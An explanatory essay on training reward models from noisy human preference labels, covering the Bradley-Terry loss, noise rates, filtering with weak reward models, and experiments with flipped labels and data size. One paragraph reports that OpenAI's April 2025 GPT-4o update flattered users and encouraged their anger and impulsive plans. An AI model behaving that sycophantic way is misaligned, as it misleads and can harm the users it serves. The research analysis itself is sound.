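# Noisy preference data and the limits of cleaning it with a weak reward model

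## Reward models, preference labels and the need for a filter

A reward model scores answers. Developers of large language models train it on records of human judgement, so that answers people prefer score higher than answers they reject, and then use the scores wherever asking a person would cost too much or take too long. They need a reward model because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, tact or good sense, although most people can say which of two answers they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore ask people to compare answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and use its scores to train a language model.

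Most of the scoring happens during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers give the language model a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and then update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A reward model is a common source of these signals. It can also be used after training, in a procedure called best-of-N. The language model writes several answers to one question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

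Developers don't need a reward model for some tasks, because a program can compare the result of a sum with the known answer or run a piece of code against tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. A unit test cannot distinguish a kind reply to a grieving person from a glib one, for example. For such tasks, a reward model is often the only way to judge replies at scale, and its mistakes are passed on to the model it is used to train.

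### From pairs to scores

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label marking the better answer. For example, the prompt might be "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" One answer explains that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments already in the leaf, and the other claims that the tree pumps yellow dye up from its roots. An annotator marks the first as better, so it is called the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. A chosen answer isn't necessarily correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison if the label is good.

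A label of this kind contains no score, so something has to turn comparisons into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It assigns every competitor a positive strength and sets the chance that one beats another equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the chance that answer A beats answer B becomes

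P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The difference inside the bracket, taken as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, is the margin. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and that amounts to making the following quantity small on average over all pairs:

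loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the correct explanation of the leaves a score of 1.2 and the false one 0.4. The strengths are then about 3.32 and 1.49, and the first makes up 69% of the total. The margin of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 gives the same probability, since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss, −log 0.69 with the natural logarithm, is about 0.37. If further training widened the margin to 3, the probability would rise to 0.95 and the loss would fall to 0.05. If the annotator had instead clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give a margin of −0.8, a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Because the loss function has no term for the possibility that the label is a mistake, training would push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

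Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and concludes that one should judge a reward model by its behaviour on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream results, rather than by its raw scores. The simplest of these measures is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, which would be 50% for random guessing.

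A reward model's pairwise accuracy is specific to the collection of pairs used to measure it. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, a standard public test, and on seven newer tests. Improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably bring improvements on the other tests. It therefore matters which pairs an accuracy figure comes from, especially when a model trained on one collection is used to check another.

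### Where the labels come from, and how they go wrong

Many labels come from paid annotators. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), 189 people recruited through the research platform Prolific labelled the public collection MultiPref, averaging 225 examples each, and roughly 1,000 crowdworkers hired through the data company Scale AI labelled another, HelpSteer2. These people work under instructions and time pressure, often on questions outside their expertise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

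Annotators often disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, re-examined MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had rated each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the items. Even on items where each group agreed internally, presumably the easier ones, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled preference to report and make one up on the spot from cues in the task. In two data sets they found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Biased errors are worse than random ones because collecting more labels does not average them out.

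Users supply labels too, by clicking a thumb up or down or by picking one of two answers shown side by side. This feedback is plentiful and comes from the people the system is for, but it records what pleased them, which may not be what was true or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained with an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this behaviour, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified it.

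The third source is other models. A developer prompts a strong language model to choose the better answer and records its choice as a pseudo-label. Much of the appeal is the low price. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a leading model at less than a cent. The book's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". But some judges seem too inconsistent to count as low-noise. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref items twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and their verdicts changed direction on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Even a perfectly consistent judge can lack knowledge of the subject. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that if a proprietary model cannot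 answer the question itself, its ranking of other models' answers is fundamentally unreliable.

So no source of preference labels is clean. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a case study that found noisy preferences regardless of where the labels came from. The noise rate e is the share of preference pairs whose label is wrong. If e = 0.2, 20 of every 100 labels are wrong.

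Using that number means assuming that one answer in each pair is really better, which may not be true of some of the pairs that split Jha's experts. "Wrong" here means contrary to the verdict a careful check would reach. The number is also an average, so a data set can have a modest e overall and still be close to worthless on its hardest pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a pair in which one answer plainly fails to follow the instruction, which nearly every annotator labels correctly, with a pair that depends on how much emotional support a reply should offer, where annotators' own tastes can make the label differ from the true preference.

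### What a filter does

The thorough way to fix noisy labels is to have careful people check every one. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, and at a dollar per pair, having a person check each one once would cost 40 million dollars. People can realistically verify only a small portion, called the checked set, and a model has to handle the rest. This model is called a filter, and it determines which pairs to keep, drop or relabel before another model trains on them.

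*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods and divides cleaning into identifying suspect pairs and treating them. To identify suspect pairs, one can prompt a language model to score both answers, take a vote among several public reward models, or look at a reward model's margin. A negative margin means that the model ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label. One of the margin-based methods trains its reward models on the same data set it will clean, so the filter learns from the labels it is meant to check, including the wrong ones.

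Developers can treat noisy preference data in three ways. Agreement filtering keeps only the pairs whose label matches the filter's preference and drops the rest. Relabelling replaces every label with the filter's preference. Flipping reverses labels only where they differ from the filter's preference. Flipping every disagreement gives the same result as relabelling, because relabelling does not change labels that already match. The distinction matters in practice because developers often flip only some disagreements, such as those with the most negative margins, and leave the doubtful ones alone.

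Filter accuracy, written *a*, is the share of pairs in the data being cleaned on which the filter prefers the truly better answer. It is easy to confuse with how often the filter agrees with the existing labels, but a filter that reproduced every annotator's mistake would agree with all the labels and catch no errors. Since nobody knows the truth for the large collection, a developer has to estimate *a* on a checked set and hope that the estimate carries over.

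With two answers to choose from, the label is either right or wrong and so is the filter, which leaves four cases.

| Label | Filter | Agreement filtering | Relabelling, or flipping every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | keeps a right label | leaves it right |
| wrong | right | drops a wrong label | makes it right |
| right | wrong | drops a right label | makes it wrong |
| wrong | wrong | keeps a wrong label | leaves it wrong |

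The filter helps in the second row and does harm in the third. The harm is worse under relabelling, which adds a wrong label to the data, than under agreement filtering, which only discards a good pair. The fourth row is easy to overlook because the label and the filter agree. Suppose the annotator of the autumn leaves pair preferred the false explanation for its confident tone, and the filter has learned the same preference. All three operations would then treat the pair as clean.

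### The circular problem

How well the cleaning works depends on the quality of the filter. The teams that most need a good filter are the least likely to have one, because a team that already had an excellent reward model would have much less reason to clean data to train another. Of two reward models, the weak one is the one with lower pairwise accuracy on correct labels, or lower potential accuracy, and the other is the strong one. Usually a team has a weak model and wants to train a strong one.

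Zhang and colleagues describe this problem openly in their work on multimodal reward models (MRMs), which score answers to prompts that include images. They start from 470,000 preference pairs that they constructed themselves, and they say that this set is relatively small and contains noise. Larger public collections exist but contain even more noise. Mixing in five of them unfiltered doubled the amount of data but lowered the model's overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. The researchers therefore want to use their reward model to remove the noise from the public sets, but they acknowledge that "this requires stronger MRMs", which the cleaned data were meant to produce. To get around this, they alternate between cleaning and retraining, and they use outside language models to re-judge the pairs on which the label and the reward model disagree.

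The problem extends beyond one group's work on images. In October 2026, *CleanRM* described learning an accurate reward model from noisy labels and only a few clean ones as an open and critical challenge. It is also unclear what "stronger" has to mean in the sentence from Zhang and colleagues. It could mean stronger than the model they already have, right more often than the labels being checked, or as good as the model they hope to end up with. A filter might meet one of these standards and fail another. Can a weak reward model clean the data for a stronger one, and if not, why not?

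## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Whether a weak reward model can clean preference data depends partly on how the labeling errors are distributed. Random errors mostly make the model trained on the data less confident and increase the number of labels it needs. If the same number of errors is concentrated on one type of question, the trained model can score the worse answer higher on those questions, however many labels it is trained on.

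### How many labels are wrong

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects noise rates from earlier work. It counts a label as wrong if it disagrees with a reference, such as a domain expert's preference.

| Who or what labelled | Data | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
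| Language models as judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models as judges | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| Language models as judges | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 22–36% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | SHP (answers from Reddit) | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

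The reward models have error rates of 21% to 37%, so as filters they would be 63% to 79% accurate. By these figures, they err about as often as the crowdworkers whose labels they might clean, although the data sets differ and newer reward models score higher on public tests.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports more recent figures from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39.0% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.8% in SHP.

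A flag is only a model's prediction that a label is wrong, and the 39% figure is probably too high. The check covered 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions*, so each answer seems to have been checked separately. A decent answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled when it is checked alone.

Wu estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, citing 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Assuming two people each err independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 63% would then mean that each is wrong about 25% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% on summaries and 73% on answers to general instructions, which would mean error rates of about 14% and 16%. The true rates could be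 higher if people tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes also count as agreement. Estimates for HH-RLHF alone range from 10% to 39%.

Software can also introduce errors. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

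### Four patterns of error

With uniform flips, every label has the same chance of being wrong. A misclick is a fair example, since it is as likely on an obvious pair as on a difficult one. Researchers often use uniform flips in experiments because they are easy to produce.

Other errors are more likely on close pairs. Gao and colleagues simulate them with an annotator who picks the better answer with probability σ(d/γ), where d is the true difference in score and a larger γ makes the annotator more erratic. At γ = 1, the annotator errs about 5% of the time when d = 3 and 45% of the time when d = 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model assumes exactly this behaviour. In their summarisation data, such an annotator would contradict the true scores on 20% to 25% of pairs, so a data set can have a substantial noise rate without breaking any assumption of the standard loss. An annotator with γ = 2 would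 halve every margin the model learns but leave the order of the answers unchanged.

The error rate can also depend on content. Annotators may make more mistakes on questions about drug interactions than on cooking questions, even when the gap in quality between the two answers is the same. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows for this by giving each pair its own probability of a flipped label. In its experiments, this probability is related to a feature based on length.

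Finally, a systematic bias pushes errors in a consistent direction. An annotator who prefers longer answers makes no extra mistakes when the longer answer is better, but may make many when it is worse. Such a bias could also come from changes in the annotator's state during the work, a possibility that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers.

### What uniform flips do to the scores

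Let p be the chance that a careful judge prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose each label then flips with probability e. The recorded label favours A if the judge preferred A and the label stayed put, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped. The observed preference for A is therefore

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) and *ROPO* (2024) use the same relation for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

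Subtracting one half from the observed preference leaves (1 − 2e)(p − ½). While e is below one half, this has the same sign as p − ½, so the better answer still wins most of the recorded comparisons, but by a smaller margin.

The shrinkage limits the margin a reward model can learn. Even if every careful judge prefers A (p = 1), only a share 1 − e of the labels favour it. In the Bradley-Terry model the margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it can be at most log((1 − e)/e). This limit is 2.20 at 10% noise and 0.41 at 40%.

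If 20 of every 100 annotators click the wrong button when comparing the two explanations of yellow leaves, a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 gives the lowest average loss, 0.50. A margin of 3 would reduce the total loss on the 80 correct labels but increase it by more on the 20 wrong ones, raising the average to 0.65.

Clear pairs lose a larger share of their margin than close ones. At 20% noise, a true margin of 2.94 shrinks to 1.21, a loss of 59%, while a true margin of 0.8 shrinks to 0.46, a loss of 42%. The shrunken margins also no longer add up across pairs. If A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, then A should lead C by 6. At 10% noise, the labels imply that A leads B by 1.83, B leads C by 1.83, and A leads C by 2.18. No three scores can produce all of those differences, so the model can only fit them approximately.

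Uniform flips also raise the number of labels needed. If each label for A counts as +1 and each label for B as −1, the expected vote is (1 − 2e)(2p − 1). For a fairly close pair, a single vote has a standard deviation near 1, so the average of n votes has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. To tell a real lead from chance with the same confidence as without flips, √n × (1 − 2e) must stay the same, so n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

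| Noise rate e | Largest margin that can be learned | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 6 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.20 | 100 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same growth in n more formally. They prove that a simplified language model, trained with a loss that corrects for a known flip rate e, has an error of at most order 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. To keep that bound fixed as e rises, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2e)².

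By this rule, 100,000 labels at 40% noise are worth about 4,000 clean ones. The rule also explains why a developer might accept a filter that throws away good pairs. If cleaning discarded half the data but cut uniform noise from 30% to 10%, each remaining label would be worth four times as much, and the smaller data set would be worth twice the original.

### Where wrong labels outnumber right ones

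All of this requires the noise rate e to be below one half. If errors depend on content, e and the factor 1 − 2e vary by type of question, so e must be below one half for each type, not just on average. For any type where e exceeds one half, the factor is negative and the preference reverses.

Suppose nine in ten prompts are everyday questions with 10% wrong labels, and the rest are about drug interactions, where annotators prefer a confident but false answer to the correct one 70% of the time. The overall noise rate is 16%. But on the drug questions, the correct answer's reward margin over the false one that best fits the labels is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so a model that fits them well will score the false answers higher.

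More labels from the same annotators would make this worse. A single label on such a pair is right 30% of the time, while the majority vote of nine annotators is right only about 10% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* expresses the expected loss on an example as the loss against the true label, weighted by the chance that the recorded label is right, plus the loss against a wrong label, weighted by the chance that the recorded label is wrong. With only two possible labels, the wrong one gets more weight once its chance passes one half.

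A reward model that cannot tell drug questions from other questions might avoid learning the wrong labels on drug questions by applying what it learned from the others. A more capable model could learn that annotators label drug questions differently, so extra capacity need not help.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) measured label noise above 50% in two data sets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. Human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. People may have misjudged the movements or cared about something the reward did not measure. In either case, a model trained on their labels would tend to learn the reverse of the intended order.

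For text the evidence is less direct. Jha found MultiPref items on which crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners. If the experts were right, most of the crowdworkers' labels on those items were wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, a measure based on reward models' margins, significantly hurt a reward model's test performance. Reversing their labels improved it, as we would expect if more than half of those labels were wrong, though the validation pairs may contain similar errors.

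Systematic bias can reverse preferences even when annotators understand the subject. Suppose annotators unknowingly add 0.5 to an answer's score for every extra hundred words. A better answer that leads by 0.8 but is 200 words shorter then trails by 0.2, and 55% of the labels on such pairs are wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot separate the bonus from quality, because a score that includes both matches the label probabilities exactly. More data would only make the model's estimate of the bonus more precise.

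### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually test how much harm flipped labels do by reversing a known share of the labels in a data set and training on the result. Wu did this with HH-RLHF, flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and testing on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. He used the Bradley-Terry loss to train DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. At each noise level, he trained DeBERTa five times and Gemma three times.

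The average margin fell to half its clean value at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. HH-RLHF already contained errors, so the total noise was higher, at about 24% and 37% if 12% of the original labels were wrong. The formula for uniform flips predicts that margins halve at 25% swaps on close pairs and sooner on clear ones. DeBERTa's result fits that prediction, but Gemma's margin halved at a higher swap rate, so the formula is only a rough guide to how a real network behaves after a single pass through the data.

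Accuracy changed much less, dropping by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where DeBERTa did no better than chance. At 10% swaps, the model's choice differed from the clean model's on 11.3% of test pairs, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences would probably occur between any two training runs. A statistical comparison with a clean model detected the 10% swaps 64% of the time and the 20% swaps every time, but a developer who has only noisy data has no clean model to compare against.

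The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With half the labels swapped, the scores barely varied, but their rank correlation with length, which depends only on their order, reached 0.39. Swapping half the labels at random removes any preference for long answers from the labels, so the tendency to score long answers higher must have come from the network or the way it was trained. A reward model trained on very noisy labels may therefore make systematic errors even if the label errors were random.

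Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, each reward model chose among them, and the clean reward model graded the choices. The gain over a random answer fell from 0.335 for the clean model to about zero at 50% swaps. This comparison favored the clean model, since it graded its own choices. Every corrupted model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

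Earlier work also found that wrong labels had a limited effect on accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public data sets with 30% of the labels flipped. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. Because guessing already gives 50% accuracy, the losses are more serious than those percentages suggest. A model with a best accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would be right about 55% of the time.

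In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. With only two possible labels, a random one is wrong half the time, so randomizing 50% of labels makes about 25% wrong. Their data set, HelpSteer2, has seven possible labels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better", with 0 for a tie. A random label points the wrong way three times in seven and is a tie once in seven, so randomizing 50% of labels reverses about 21% and turns about 7% into ties. If a tie counts as half an error, the error rate is again about 25%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss designed for graded labels and tested it on two public benchmarks.

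| Random labels | Roughly equivalent wrong labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The averages hide differences between types of question. With 75% random labels, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 74.3%, but on its hard chat questions it fell from 72.8% to 54.8%, close to guessing. Mistakes about the strength of a preference had little effect. Even when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label up or down by one level, which can create or break a tie but cannot turn a win into a loss, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench.

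Gao and colleagues measured the effect of label noise on the language model itself. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and dialogue replies, treated those labels as correct, and then added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They trained a smaller language model on the pairs with DPO and counted how often the large reward model scored its answers higher than those of the same model before this training.

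Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This steepening fits the sample-size rule, under which the number of labels needed rises sixteenfold between 10% and 40% noise. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Keeping only the pairs with confident labels helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped uniformly. The confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no developer has such a model in practice.

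### Why planted errors may understate the harm

Gao and colleagues found that uniform flips and errors concentrated on close pairs did similar damage at the same overall rate. They concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type does not. But when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the highest margins, most of the signal remained, while reversing the 30% with the lowest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. After the low-margin reversal, DeBERTa's predictions differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as after randomly swapping 50% of pairs.

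The two findings are compatible if the effect of noise depends on the local noise rate. In every condition that Gao and colleagues tested below 50% noise, each pair's label was still more likely to be right than wrong, so enough data could recover the order. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which made the local noise rate 100% relative to the original labels. This is more extreme than ordinary confusion over close pairs, and the local rate does not explain why low-margin pairs mattered so much more than high-margin ones. Wu's result also seems to conflict with the finding in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that reversing the weakest 20% of pairs helped. The two studies may have selected different kinds of pairs, since a low margin can mean either that the answers are close or that a model's ranking contradicts the label.

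Real errors probably fall between uniform flips and complete reversal. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and then, on some trials, presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not object on 91% of these 200 trials, and often praised the substituted answer. This fits the argument by Ghafouri and colleagues that cues in the task shape many preferences and bias the errors, but it does not measure the noise rate in ordinary annotation, where nobody swaps the answers.

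Errors on close pairs may do less harm in one respect, because the worse of two similar answers is only slightly worse. But best-of-N often involves choosing among similar candidates, and repeated small mistakes in favour of length can shift a language model far towards longer answers during training.

Researchers who test with random flips also have an advantage over developers, because they flip only the training labels and leave the test labels unchanged. If real annotators prefer long answers in the training pairs, they will prefer them in the held-out pairs too. A reward model that has learned to prefer length will be marked correct when it repeats their mistakes, so its measured accuracy may rise as its judgement gets worse.

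## What a small preference set cannot teach or measure

Having too few preference pairs, like shared bias, can lead a team to misjudge its own reward model. Preference sets stay small because people have to make the comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) needed thousands of hours of labellers' time to collect about 65,000 comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) still describes this labour as the main bottleneck. A small set limits both what the reward model can learn and how well the team can tell whether the model has improved.

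### How accuracy grows with the number of pairs

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people prefer. Each doubling of the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, so the last 56,000 comparisons added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

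A reward model may learn almost nothing from a very small preference set. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The 2,000 figure may partly reflect the experimental setup, because larger models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to do much better than chance, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

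Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much better the selected answers became, rather than the reward model's accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores and the labels. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them for best-of-N selection, and recorded the highest true score that any N achieved. The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels.

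In their theory, growth is slow because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot lead a developer to anything better than the best of those. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the expected lead of the best of k answers over the average grows only as √(2 log k). When Aouad and colleagues made 33.6% of the labels contradict the true scores, with most errors on close pairs, the results still followed the same growth curve, though the fit was slightly worse. Noise still matters, because the theory predicts this curve only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

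### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of paying annotators. They built about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

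On tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or an off-topic reply, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On tests with checkable answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge, only the largest model improved throughout. The smallest improved on none of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every size, whether the labels came from users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

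This may reflect the tests as much as the models. With more training, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the test labels favour long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues also had the reward models choose among 256 answers and scored the choices on two benchmarks with AI judges. Scores improved up to about 10 million training pairs on Arena Hard, which instructs its judge to value concise answers, but the largest model's score peaked at 0.6 million pairs on AlpacaEval, which gives no such instruction.

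But style cannot be the whole explanation. Adjusting for length and formatting hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where loss still did not fall with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that noisy test labels and other conflicts of taste also contribute. Whatever the cause, developers cannot count on more votes to improve judgement of tone or tact.

They also trained the 72-billion-parameter model directly on three smaller preference sets, without the forum data. The table gives the model's accuracy, adjusted for style.

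| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8% | 73.7% | 87.8% |
| General knowledge (PPE) | 70.2% | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Users' preferences (PPE) | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Hard chat questions (RewardBench) | 84.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4% | 69.6% | 60.5% |

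The smallest set would have to double nearly seven times to match the largest. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, that would produce a gain of seven or eight points, but the changes range from a gain of 15 to a loss of 9. The sets differ in content as well as size, so size alone did not cause these differences.

Forum training made up for much of what the smallest set lacked. When the model learned from the 15 million forum pairs first and then from the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, it scored 77.2% on the first mathematics test, close to the 79.4% it reached with 800,000 pairs and no forum training.

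### Kinds of prompt missing from the set

Training changes a reward model's scores only in response to the pairs in the training set. If no pair concerns drug interactions, many different ways of scoring such answers fit the data equally well, and the model's scores for them depend on whatever carries over from other questions. Surface cues such as length and tone carry over easily because every answer has them.

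Length is also among the first things a reward model learns. Early in training, the model that Wang and colleagues followed was right on 82% of pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and slowly rose on the second. A small preference set may run out before accuracy on the second group has risen much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that smaller language models trained on preference pairs rely more heavily on length.

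Stiennon and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Good judgement can also carry over to topics missing from the training pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 800,000 pairs from only Stack Exchange's mathematics board. It scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from the whole network. Models trained on as many pairs from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0% and 69.0% respectively, so the source of the votes mattered more than the range of topics. A missing topic is presumably most dangerous when the best reply is the opposite of what the training pairs reward, for example a short reply or a refusal.

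In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the set of 600 comparisons covered just two prompts, while the set of 300,000 covered a thousand. Part of the benefit of a larger set may therefore come from its wider variety of prompts.

In a small set, even uniform label flips can also teach the wrong preference on a rare topic by chance. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns drug interactions, so that a set of 5,000 pairs contains about five. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 6% chance that most of the five are wrong. At 35% noise, the chance is 24%. With 500 such pairs, the chance would be close to zero at either noise rate.

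### Fewer clean pairs or more noisy ones

A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between a small, carefully labeled set and a large, carelessly labeled one. By the rule that n pairs with uniform noise e are worth n(1 − 2e)² clean ones, 50,000 pairs at 10% noise are worth 32,000, while 200,000 pairs at 35% noise are worth only 18,000. For the larger set to match the smaller one, it would need about 356,000 pairs at the same noise rate, or a noise rate of 30% at the same size.

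Combining the two sets would give 250,000 pairs at 30% noise, worth 40,000 clean ones, so adding the noisy pairs would help a little. But if a set has 10% noise and a team doubles it with pairs that have more than about 33% noise, the mixture is worth less than the original set. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they doubled their data with unfiltered public pairs. Either those pairs were very noisy or their errors were not uniform. Liu and colleagues also found that accumulating uncurated pairs does not steadily improve results.

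This arithmetic holds only when the noise is uniform, because a large set can still do harm on a topic where most of its labels are wrong. The arithmetic also doesn't account for coverage, since the larger set may contain kinds of prompts that the smaller one lacks.

Going from 18,000 clean pairs to 32,000 matters less than it might seem. It is less than one doubling, and at the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, it would add about 0.9 points of accuracy, a gain that would take a very good test to detect.

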